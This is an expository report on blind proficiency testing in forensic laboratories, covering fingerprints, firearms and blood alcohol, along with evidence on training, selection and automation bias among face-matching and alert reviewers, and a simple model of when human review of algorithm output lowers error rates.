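The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in September 2015 with four fake blood samples. By the end of 2018, its analysts had completed about 900 blind tests in six of the laboratory's seven sections. The laboratory uses blind tests to supplement declared tests and aims for them to make up 5% of the caseload in each discipline.

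To test the blood-alcohol analysts, the laboratory's quality division buys human blood with a known alcohol content in the same type of tube the police use. Staff invent a driver and an offence, and fill in the paperwork in two styles of handwriting, one for the officer and one for the person who drew the blood. The police supply a genuine case number, and a real officer agrees to be named on the request. The kit then goes to the police property room, so that it reaches the laboratory by the same route as real evidence. Analysts know that the programme exists but not which samples are tests.

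Between September 2015 and July 2018, the section's eight analysts completed 317 of these tests with no unsatisfactory results and recognised fewer than 5% of them as tests. For the section as a whole, the formula gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1.3% for the 228 samples that contained alcohol and 3.3% for the 89 that did not. These bounds do not apply to individual analysts.

Fingerprint results were less reassuring. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), from CSAFE, a publicly funded centre for forensic statistics, summarises an analysis of 376 prints that the quality division put into 144 blind cases over two years. Examiners made no false identifications, and when the database search returned the right candidate, they missed it only twice. But they concluded that 41% of the prints had no match, although the person who left each print was in the database.

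The researchers also used software to score each print's quality from 0 to 100. They called prints above 65 "good", those from 45 to 65 "bad" and those below 45 "ugly".

| Print quality | Correct | Missed match | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good (133 prints) | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad (114 prints) | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Ugly (126 prints) | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

Most of the misses began with the database search. The right person appeared among the top ten candidates for only 41.7% of the prints, although the prints' quality suggested 53.4%. A commercial comparison test would not have revealed this, because examiners receive the known prints and do not search a database. The blind test is more useful for measuring how often an agency's system finds the right person, but it does not isolate an examiner's ability to compare two prints, because its results combine the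 examiner's mistakes with the software's.

That may be why the laboratory's own tally looks so much better. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* reports that the fingerprint section had completed 141 blind tests by the end of 2018, all successfully. "Successfully" presumably means that the examiners handled the available candidates correctly, whether or not they found the person who left the print.

### When caution counts as a pass

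Houston's firearms examiners also have no errors on record, but that result depends even more on how inconclusive answers are scored. In these tests, examiners decide whether two bullets, or two cartridge cases, came from the same gun. Neuman and colleagues analysed 51 blind cases reported between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match, but they often reached no conclusion.

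| Items compared | True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullets | Same gun | 192 | 83 | 109 |
| Bullets | Different guns | 72 | 13 | 59 |
| Cartridge cases | Same gun | 194 | 184 | 10 |
| Cartridge cases | Different guns | 71 | 24 | 47 |

The laboratory rated all of these answers satisfactory. When the items came from different guns, examiners said so in only 37 of 143 comparisons (26%). An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would also have made no false identifications.

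The upper bound on the error rate depends considerably on which comparisons are counted. With no false identifications in 143 comparisons, the bound is 2.1%. Counting only the 37 conclusive answers, as PCAST preferred, raises it to 7.8%. Even that bound is too low, because the formula assumes independent comparisons and many of these came from the same case.

Neuman and colleagues argue, reasonably, that damaged bullets may not carry enough information for a conclusion, and that examiners who had to choose between "same" and "different" would sometimes choose wrongly. The laboratory also deliberately picked hard items, including bullets from Glock pistols, whose barrels leave poor marks. So the 40% rate of inconclusive answers across the programme is probably not the rate in casework.

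It is hard to tell justified caution from a habit of avoiding risk. One way to distinguish them is to record, before the test, which items contain enough information for a firm answer. The firearms manager usually had an idea of this in advance, but the laboratory did not record it consistently. Without that record, the scorer has to decide whether an "inconclusive" was fair after learning what the examiner said.

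A proficiency test for reviewers of live alerts has to report sensitivity and specificity together, because a reviewer can get a perfect score on either one by giving the same answer every time. Confirming every gun alert, for example, means never missing a gun, but it also sends the police to a student holding a bag of crisps. Dismissing every alert has the opposite result. The test also needs a rule for "not sure" answers, and it is sensible to score them by what the agency would do with them. If an uncertain alert goes to the police, it should count as a confirmation.

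### Fictional weapons and fixed test sets

Airport X-ray screening uses a blind test called threat image projection, which inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a bag for the screener to spot during ordinary work. It tests only how well the screener reads the image, whereas the covert tests that PCAST mentioned, with real objects in luggage, test the whole checkpoint. However, each extra test image costs very little. Because the operator knows which images contain an inserted weapon, it can calculate each screener's sensitivity.

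Inserting test weapons makes screeners see weapons more often than they otherwise would. A screener who expects one every hour may search more carefully than a school security officer who has never seen a real gun on camera. The screener's score may therefore overstate how well they would detect weapons without the tests, although the extra attention is useful while the testing continues.

The UK's PERFORMS scheme for people who read breast-screening images uses test sets instead. When all readers judge the same cases, a scheme can compare them directly and score software in the same way. Random insertions into live work are worse for comparing people, since one person may get harder items than another. But readers know when they are taking a separate test set, which is the usual weakness of a declared test. An agency could reasonably use both methods, with a fixed set to compare reviewers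 and disguised items to see how they perform on an ordinary shift.

### Cost, disguise and false records

In 2016, PCAST expected blind testing to be in wide use within five years, at least in large laboratories, but Swofford cites a 2020 figure of only 11%. Laboratory directors had long said that blind testing would cost too much and take too much time.

Houston's experience partly answers that objection. The laboratory built its programme without substantially increasing its budget, but it already had a quality division separate from the analysts. It also created a group of case managers to handle communication between the analysts and the police, because an analyst who can telephone the investigator or open the police file will soon discover that a case is fake. Small laboratories may have neither a separate quality division nor case managers. Sharing test samples would cut the cost, and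 in 2018 Houston gave some of its blood samples to other laboratories for pilot studies.

The low number of blind tests remains a problem even in Houston. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) lists 74 blind tests completed in March and April 2026. Nearly half were in toxicology, one was an ordinary firearms case, and none was a fingerprint comparison. At its target of one case a month, the firearms section as a whole would need 25 years to reach 299 cases.

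Blind tests are also hard to disguise, because examiners notice small things. One fingerprint analyst spotted a fake because "no one holds a crowbar like this", and a firearms examiner recognised a gun that "smelled familiar". Examiners in a Dutch police laboratory identified three of the 21 blind tests mixed in with 779 real cases. Houston's director offers a $10 gift card to anyone who correctly reports a blind test and collects a dollar from anyone who is wrong. The quality division learns from the bet what gave the test away, and according to the article the bet has also helped win over staff who might have resented the deception.

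Tests should be much easier to disguise as real work when they use electronic alerts rather than physical evidence. The FBI researchers who ran the 2011 fingerprint study thought that blind tests across many laboratories would be "complex to the point of infeasibility" for work on physical evidence, which they distinguished from work on electronic images. A camera alert is already an electronic image, so an agency could put an old alert with a known answer back into the queue, provided it changed the date and the reviewer did not recognise the place.

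A more serious objection is that fake cases can leave false records in databases that the police use. The sheriff's office lets Houston add five volunteers' fingerprints to the regional system under invented names and removes them after the tests. Houston had not secured a similar arrangement for the national DNA database when *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* appeared. It keeps its mock cartridge cases out of the national ballistics database. The fake evidence can also be wrong. One analyst reported both cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. Further testing showed that the analyst was right and that the quality division had probably contaminated the sample.

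If a test places fake gun alerts among live ones, a reviewer may confirm a fake and armed officers may respond. Software can prevent this by stopping every test alert once the reviewer decides. But the test then doesn't cover how the decision is passed on, which is the step that failed at Kenwood High School. An agency would have to test that step separately, with a drill that the police know about in advance.

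## What training and selection do for accuracy

Reviewers may owe their accuracy to instruction, to years of practice with someone correcting their mistakes, or to natural ability they had before they took the job. An agency whose reviewers do badly on a proficiency test will probably send them on a course, which is the right response only if instruction matters most. If practice matters most, the agency needs a supply of items with known answers, and if natural ability does, it should test applicants before hiring them. The best evidence comes from face comparison, because psychologists have tested professionals and members of the public on the same photographs.

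### Passport officers at their desks

For *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office during normal working hours. In the most realistic of three tests, 34 students went from desk to desk and handed numbered cards to 30 officers. Officers typed in the number, saw a photograph for ten seconds and decided whether it showed the student in front of them. About half the photographs showed someone else. The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones.

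Real checks are harder than this test, in which the photographs were only days old and the researchers picked each lookalike from just 17 students of the same sex. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, 60 of them real, a reviewer with the same error rates would send the police about 56 real alerts and 132 false ones, so the predictive value would be 30%.

Length of service did not predict the passport officers' accuracy on any of the three tests, although they had been in the job for more than eight years on average and a few for over twenty. When 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs, the officers took much longer and did no better overall. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of photograph pairs, 30 officers averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the 194 people whose scores set the norm. Passport officers also did no better than students at checking candidate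 lists, according to *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015).

All but three of the officers had taken a short training module on comparing faces part by part, so neither instruction nor experience seems to have helped them much. But individual scores varied widely, from below 70% to 100% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

White and colleagues suggest that the officers did not learn from experience because they rarely found out whether their decisions were right. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of officers who did get feedback.

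### Four courses, tested before and after

The Sydney module might simply have been poor. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed the materials of eleven courses for police, passport, border and intelligence staff in several countries. All eleven taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half stated that the task is difficult, and only two mentioned error rates. Many organisations still treat attendance as evidence of competence.

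The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses, alongside control groups who took unrelated or ineffective training.

| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None on three tests |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 Australian government staff | None on three tests |
| Three days, face to face | 32 UK police staff | Better on two tests with good photographs, none on casework images |

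The casework test matters most because its images came from the police service and resembled the trainees' real work. After three days of training, the police staff scored 72% on it, compared with 71% for the student controls.

These experiments did not randomly assign staff to take a course or go without, and the controls for the half-day course were online workers paid $2 each. Everyone took the second set of tests soon after training, so the study could not detect a skill that develops later on the job. But neither weakness is likely to have hidden a large immediate gain among 204 people.

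Before the second set of tests, 93% of the half-day trainees said the course had made them more accurate. A course like this could make a reviewer more dangerous, because someone who wrongly believes they have improved has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

Teaching people which features to concentrate on has worked better than the professional courses, and in much less time. Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, describe an earlier experiment in which novices spent six minutes learning to focus on the features that best predicted forensic face examiners' success, including ears, scars and moles. The novices' accuracy rose by 6%, about half of the examiners' advantage. Many of the professional courses instead taught staff to sort features into categories, such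 as round or square faces. Towler and colleagues had already found that classifying face shapes does not help.

*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a recent paper on face matching, puts the benefit of courses lasting hours or days at around 6% or nothing, so 6% may be near the limit for short courses.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms on one test

Some people are much better at comparing faces than the passport officers were. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested five groups on the same 20 pairs of photographs, 12 showing one person and eight showing two. The researchers chose pairs that had been hard for people and for older algorithms. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from strong support for the same person to strong support for different people.

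The researchers scored the ratings by the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(same-person rating > different-person rating) + ½ P(the two ratings are equal)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share above the 95th percentile of students |
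| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 5%, by definition |

Facial examiners make slow, detailed comparisons that can be used in court, while the study's "facial reviewers" make quicker ones to produce leads. The study's super-recognisers had an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces but no formal training in it. The differences in accuracy among these three groups were not statistically significant.

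The students took the test in one sitting, while the other groups had three months and could use software tools, so time and effort may explain part of the gap between students and examiners. The fingerprint examiners are a better comparison because they had the same three months and were used to careful forensic work, but had no special training in faces. Their median was well below the facial examiners', which suggests a skill specific to faces.

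The source of the examiners' skill is less clear. They receive long training and mentoring from senior colleagues, but people who are already good with faces may also be more likely to apply for the job. An earlier experiment by Phillips, White and colleagues suggests that talent is not the whole explanation. The examiners' lead over other participants was greatest when they had longer to look, and turning the faces upside down reduced their accuracy less than it reduced students' accuracy. People with unusually good memories for faces lose more accuracy than others do when faces are inverted. Examiners therefore seem to process faces differently from naturally gifted people, and presumably learned to do so. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, a recent study, likewise credits their proficiency to training and experience "rather than innate ability alone".

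Three days of instruction did not produce these signs of expertise in the UK police staff. If examiners learn their skill, they probably learn it over years of supervised casework. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020) reported that no study had followed the development of professional face-matching skill over time.

A job title is a poor guide to an individual's ability. Every specialist group in the 2018 experiment included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of one person's accuracy, because only eight pairs tested for false identifications. For someone who made no errors on those eight, the formula for proficiency tests gives an upper bound of 31% on their false identification rate.

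The experiment's algorithm scores are out of date. An algorithm from 2015 scored 0.68, level with the students, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96, above the median examiner. GAO's claim that 73% of trained analysts were less accurate than the best algorithm appears to come from this experiment, although the 73% also covered the untrained super-recognisers. By 2020 the Sydney workshop treated the best algorithms as equal to the best people, but warned that the error rates of commercial products differed by orders of magnitude. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) describes current systems as superior to humans in some cases. So a reviewer may well be checking software that is better than they are at comparing two faces.

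### Fingerprints and baggage X-rays

Practice appears to help more in fingerprint work. In *The emergence of perceptual expertise with fingerprints over time*, Searston and Tangen (2017) tested 24 new trainees in a fingerprint unit every three months for a year. The trainees improved on all four measures of expertise, mostly in the first three months. Those who did well early also tended to do well at the end, which suggests that natural ability mattered too.

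*Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (2014) describes an experiment that seems to conflict with this. Trainees with about 3.5 years' experience were roughly as accurate as qualified experts with 17.5 years. But new trainees, who had taken a five-week full-time course or worked for six months, were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar non-matching ones. They were only more reluctant to declare a match. The two studies used different measures, and the 2014 experiment compared separate groups instead of following one group over time, so they may conflict less than they seem to. On either account, a few years in a fingerprint unit make people much better at the task.

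The new trainees' caution could easily pass for skill. Researchers separate the two with a pair of numbers, *d′* for the ability to tell matches from non-matches and *c* for the tendency to answer "different":

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The measure *d′* equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true matches that a person calls a match, *F* is the share of non-matches that they call a match, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A novice who accepts 80% of true matches and 30% of non-matches has a *d′* of about 1.37. If a course makes the novice more cautious but no more skilled, and they now accept only 10% of non-matches, they will also accept only about 53% of true matches. An agency that counted only false confirmations would call the course a success even though *d′* had not changed.

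A short lesson can also help with fingerprints. In three experiments with 551 people, Growns and colleagues taught participants to look for rare ridge features, such as dots and enclosures, because two prints that share a rare feature are more likely to come from the same finger. Novices and working examiners both improved. In the first experiment, however, the trained novices' *d′* rose from 0.84 to 1.01, while the untrained group's fell from 0.47 to 0.28. About half of the apparent benefit came from the untrained group getting worse, perhaps through tiredness or boredom.

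Airport X-ray screening has the most encouraging results. *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners* followed 97 screeners at a European airport through about eight months of training on software that adapts to the individual. Each was supposed to do at least one 20-minute session a week. The screeners took a detection test at the beginning, middle and end, and their performance rose substantially. Schwaninger and Hofer also found large gains in detection and faster responses after this type of training. Schwaninger chairs a Swiss research centre that develops such software, as CASRA's *News & Newsletter* shows, so confirmation from researchers without a commercial interest would be valuable.

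Selection explains part of the difference between screeners and other people. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (2019) notes that many European airports test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them. But selection can't explain why the same 97 people improved over eight months, although taking the same test three times may account for some of the gain.

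Screeners may gain more from training than passport officers because they have more to learn. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) notes that many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in reality. New screeners have seldom seen a gun in an X-ray image, whereas new passport officers have looked at faces all their lives. If this explanation is right, reviewers of weapon and gunshot alerts could be more like screeners than passport officers. Most people know what a pistol looks like in a photograph, but they have little experience recognizing one from a few dark pixels in someone's hand, or telling a gunshot from a firework on a distant microphone.

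### The answer that never arrives

People don't improve much at a task without learning which of their answers were wrong. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that real weapons are too rare to give airport screeners regular feedback, so airports provide it through threat image projection, which shows screeners fictional weapons.

A few corrected examples are not enough to improve accuracy. All eleven courses that Towler and colleagues reviewed included exercises with feedback, but the short courses they tested made no difference to accuracy. Feedback seems more promising when it comes from a more skilled colleague over a longer period. Towler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were poor at matching faces did better on later tests after working with people who were good at it. Facial examiners get similar feedback from mentors,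 who comment on their analysis of individual features as well as on their final answers.

Feedback should also cover both kinds of error. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of security professionals who check identity cards, recommends practice with a wide variety of photographs, because the same person can look very different between pictures. A trainee who sees only impostors may learn to be suspicious without learning how much an honest cardholder's appearance can vary.

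In the first experiment of *You shall not pass* (2020), different-person pairs made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the total, and participants got immediate feedback on each mistake. Even with this feedback, they shifted their threshold for reporting a different-person pair when such pairs were rare. A reviewer who trains on a set in which half the alerts are real could therefore learn a threshold that doesn't suit a live queue in which 1% are.

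Reviewers get very little feedback from live alerts. Police follow up only on confirmed alerts, and even those visits don't always show whether the alert was correct, because failing to find a gun doesn't prove there never was one.

The feedback reviewers do get is also lopsided. A reviewer who sends officers to a student with a bag of crisps will learn of the mistake, but one who dismisses an alert for a real gun may never find out if nobody fires it. Over time, this could teach reviewers to dismiss more alerts without making them any better at recognising guns, much as the new fingerprint trainees became cautious before they became accurate. A reviewer who fears missing a school shooting far more than wasting an officer's time may instead come to dismiss fewer alerts. Which way reviewers shift probably depends on which mistake their employer punishes.

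If an agency already tests its reviewers with old alerts, the software could correct some of this by showing the answer right after each decision. The same items would then serve as both test and training, provided the agency kept adding new ones so that reviewers didn't just memorize the images.

### Choosing people who are already good at it

Selection can raise accuracy immediately. According to White and colleagues' workshop report, the ability to identify faces is stable over time, is largely genetic and can be measured about as reliably as IQ. The report also summarises 29 comparisons of professionals with novices from 12 papers. Most groups of staff who make quick, routine face comparisons did no better than novices, while forensic examiners and super-recognisers reliably did better.

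In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven super-recognisers took a difficult test with pictures of faces and bodies. They averaged 97%, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only seven super-recognisers. Talent may also help with newer problems. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that 283 super-recognisers were better at spotting synthetic faces than 381 people of typical ability. Earlier training programmes had mixed results in improving this skill.

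An agency that wants to hire super-recognisers first has to identify them. *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) found that researchers disagree on how to define and identify them. A high score on one short test is partly luck, so the Sydney workshop defined expertise as "the consistent demonstration of superior performance" on tasks representative of the work. The definition deliberately leaves out training and experience.

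The test must closely resemble the job. The Sydney passport officers' scores on the Glasgow test only moderately predicted how well they spotted wrong photographs at the desk, and did not predict how well they accepted right ones. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, a recent study, also reports low correlations between different face-matching tests. Skill with faces does not appear to extend to other objects, so there is no reason to expect a super-recogniser to be especially good at reviewing weapon alerts.

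The 2025 study by Phillips and colleagues gives agencies a more precise way to select people who will work with an algorithm. It used ratings of 84 pairs of photographs by 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, and averaged each person's ratings with those of a 2017 algorithm. The algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.947. Adding a person's ratings generally improved on that result if the person's own AUC was within 0.092 of the algorithm's (at least 0.855). Most people with lower scores made the result worse.

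When the researchers combined only the suitable people's ratings with the algorithm's, and used the algorithm alone in place of the others, the average AUC was 0.969. They picked the 0.092 cut-off from the same people they then scored, so a new group might do slightly worse, although the pattern held on a second test. The cut-off would also have to be measured again for a better algorithm, because a person would have less room to improve on it. Participants gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's, unlike in most alert review.

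*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, a recent paper, warns that even super-recognisers may be swayed by details such as the severity of a crime or a colleague's earlier decision, as forensic scientists have been. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends of the scale, whereas examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more often. A police officer who receives a confirmed match needs to know how sure the reviewer was, and an examiner's rating may be a better guide to that, even if a super-recogniser is just as accurate.

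### What a course can still teach

The face-comparison experiments do not show that training standards are pointless. Towler and colleagues measured whether trainees could match faces straight after a course, but reviewers need to know other things too. At Kenwood High School, for example, a clear rule about who calls the police, and practice in following it, might have stopped the principal from acting on a cancelled alert.

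Professional training may change how people report their conclusions. In the 2018 experiment by Phillips and colleagues, forensic professionals, including fingerprint examiners with no special training in faces, gave fewer high-confidence answers than students and super-recognisers did. The researchers suggest that forensic training of any kind may teach people to avoid confident mistakes. Forensic work could also attract cautious people, so the experiment is weaker evidence than a before-and-after test would be.

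Reviewers can also learn when not to decide. Forensic face examiners usually check whether an image is good enough before they compare it with another, which helps them avoid errors on unusable images. A course can teach this check, the system's known error rates, and what to write down. Good notes don't make the original decision more accurate, but they let a supervisor find out why it was wrong. Surprisingly, few of the eleven courses mentioned error rates, though all of them covered facial anatomy.

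An agency can test this knowledge as easily as it tests accuracy. It can give trainees an unusable image and see whether they decline to judge it, or send them a cancelled alert and see whether they still call the police. The half-day course would have met a standard that specified only hours of attendance, even though it left 204 people no more accurate and nearly all of them convinced that they had improved.

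## Reviewing when the algorithm's answer is already known

Most of the face-matching tests in the training studies gave people two photographs and no hint of the answer. A reviewer of alerts starts with the software's answer, such as a flagged gun or a face at the top of a list, and has to work out whether it is wrong. Someone can be good at comparing photographs and still be bad at reviewing alerts, because the job also requires knowing when to trust the software over one's own eyes.

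The best-known risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence gives good reason to doubt it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes it as reliance so heavy that the technology "usurps rather than supplements" the examiner's judgement.

### What a label does to a judgement

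Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how seeing a stated answer affected the judgments of 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. A control group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from either a computer or a human. For each pair, about half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the other, so the labels gave no real information.

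| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%, and the volunteers' ability to tell the pairs apart (*d′*) did not change measurably. But the threshold *c* fell from 0.27 with the "different" label to 0.05 with the "same" label, meaning that people who saw "same person" needed less resemblance before they agreed. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed this shift.

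In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that accuracy fell on wrongly labelled pairs in all three experiments. They suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. The steady *d′* in the Maryland experiment counts against that explanation and also suggests that telling reviewers to look harder may not help much.

False positives rose by eight percentage points between the two labels. That is not a very large increase, and the participants were members of the public taking a low-pressure paper test. But the effect seems to be stronger with difficult images. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked.

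Numerical scores have a less consistent effect. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a photograph of a robber and three candidates, and randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On average, people rated the candidate with the 98 as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the 84. When asked to identify the robber, however, they chose the three candidates about equally often. More worryingly, 110 of the 149 named somebody, although all three candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found online. Being shown a list at all seems to have misled these people more than the scores did.

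### Lookalikes from a large database

A database search makes the reviewer's comparison harder by design, since it looks for the people who most resemble the one in the photograph. Suppose that one stranger in a million looks enough like a suspect to fool a reviewer. If *q* is that probability and the database holds *N* strangers, the chance that it contains at least one such lookalike is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

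If one person in a million is a lookalike, the chance that a database contains at least one is 0.3% for 3,000 people and 63% for a million. A database of ten million should contain about ten, and good software will put them at the top of the list. *Beyond minutiae*, a 2025 paper on fingerprints, notes that the prints a search returns grow more alike as the algorithms improve. The false match to Brandon Mayfield after the Madrid bombings began with a search through tens of millions of prints.

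The clearest measurement for faces comes from the Australian Passport Office, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The researchers used commercial software to search more than a million passport photographs and return the eight faces most like each applicant. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the eight matched.

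| Group | People | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The passport staff checked about 60 such lists a day in their normal work, but this experience had evidently not made them more accurate than untrained people. Individual passport officers and examiners scored between 20% and 85%, and their scores were unrelated to length of service. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, but they missed true matches as often as everyone else. There were only seven examiners, so the size of their lead is uncertain.

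In an older experiment with line-ups of ten faces chosen by people, participants were wrong about 30% of the time. That experiment used photographs taken minutes apart, whereas the passport photographs were often taken six to ten years apart, and ageing makes a true match harder to spot. But ageing can't explain why people also did so badly on lists that contained no match. The researchers attribute the poor results to the lookalikes selected by the software. They saw a further hint of this in the results by ethnic group. Participants were slightly less accurate on white applicants (48%) than on others (52%), the reverse of what such studies usually find. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had far more white faces from which to choose lookalikes.

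In a separate benchmark, the same software had put the right face in the top eight about 90% of the time. The researchers suggest halving such scores to estimate how well the software and its users perform together. This estimate is rough but closer to what an investigator needs than the benchmark score alone.

### The top of the list

Fingerprint examiners are much better than passport staff at rejecting wrong candidates, but the order of the list also affects their work. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested 23 working examiners without telling them. Each examiner received 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality among their normal cases. Half the marks came with 10 candidates and half with 20, and examiners had to reach a conclusion on each one.

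Most lists contained no match. In the rest, the researchers put the matching print first, near the top, near the bottom or last, and varied the same print's position between examiners. This makes the experiment unusually strong, because if examiners treat the same pair of prints differently, they must be responding to something other than the prints.

Across 55,200 comparisons, the examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches, either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive. The matching print's position on the list had no overall effect on how often they missed it, but position did affect how long they looked, and they spent the most time on first place. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list than one in first place. This difference largely disappeared in slow comparisons. The study did not assign examiners to work quickly or slowly, so haste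 may be only part of the reason.

The examiners made 49 false identifications, mostly of candidates in the first two places on the list. Thirty-seven of these may have been misclicks, because the examiner had marked two or more candidates in one list as the match, but the pattern was similar when these were excluded. In the 20-candidate lists that did contain the right print, all four false identifications were of prints listed above it.

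Dror and Wertheim take mistaken identifications near the top of the list as evidence that position itself misleads examiners. This argument is weaker than the one for missed matches. They describe moving only the matching print in their first experiment, so the wrong candidates near the top were probably also the ones most like the mark. Examiners who ignored the rankings might have made some of the same mistakes.

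### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which participants looked for pairs of photographs that showed two different people. They missed 25% of them when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when one pair in ten was.

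Because of this rare-target effect, a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers may overstate the skill of the people who take it. In the Australian experiment, half the lists contained the applicant, but by one estimate 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent application about every seven working days.

Which mistake becomes more common depends on which cases are rare. At a border, almost every traveller is who they claim to be, so the effect makes reviewers more likely to accept an impostor. In a queue of gun alerts, where perhaps one in 100 is real, it makes them more likely to dismiss a real one. Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to accept the system's answer in both cases. The two effects therefore reinforce each other at the border but oppose each other for gun alerts, and the face experiments can't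 show which would be stronger there.

Mueller and colleagues studied the border case with a real algorithm. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches. Participants judged each pair on their own, then again after seeing the algorithm's result. They knew that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. It made no mistakes on these pairs, so participants could have scored 100% by copying its answers, but none did.

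About half the participants saw only "match" or "mismatch", and the others saw a similarity score from 0 to 1. Both groups became equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches. The score seems to have helped by showing when the algorithm was close to its threshold, because people changed their confidence less on those pairs. This is a small reason to give reviewers the score instead of only the verdict.

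### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

Overriding a machine is useful only if it removes more errors than it creates. Let *e* be the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. With nobody checking, the error rate is *e*. With a reviewer, it is:

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

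This is lower than *e* only if:

*e* · *h* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

An algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who corrects 60% of them fixes 60 outputs. To improve overall accuracy, the reviewer must spoil fewer than 60 of the 900 correct outputs, so *f* must stay below 6.7%. If the algorithm is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer fixes six outputs and must spoil fewer than six of the other 990, which lowers the limit on *f* to 0.6%.

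The better the software, the less a reviewer can improve its results. Mueller and colleagues used an error-free algorithm, so every override made the results worse.

The inequality also shows why an unaided test is not enough. Imagine a reviewer who ignores the software completely and has an accuracy of *a* on both its right and its wrong outputs. This reviewer corrects a share *a* of its mistakes and spoils a share 1 − *a* of its right answers. Putting those values into the inequality gives:

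*a* > 1 − *e*

A reviewer who ignores the software's answer has to be more accurate than the software to improve the results. If the software is 90% accurate and the reviewer is 80% accurate, replacing its answers with the reviewer's would double the error rate from 10% to 20%. The same reviewer could still be useful by overriding the software only when something was clearly wrong, such as a visible scar on one face and not the other. A test of unaided comparison doesn't measure how well reviewers limit their overrides to such cases.

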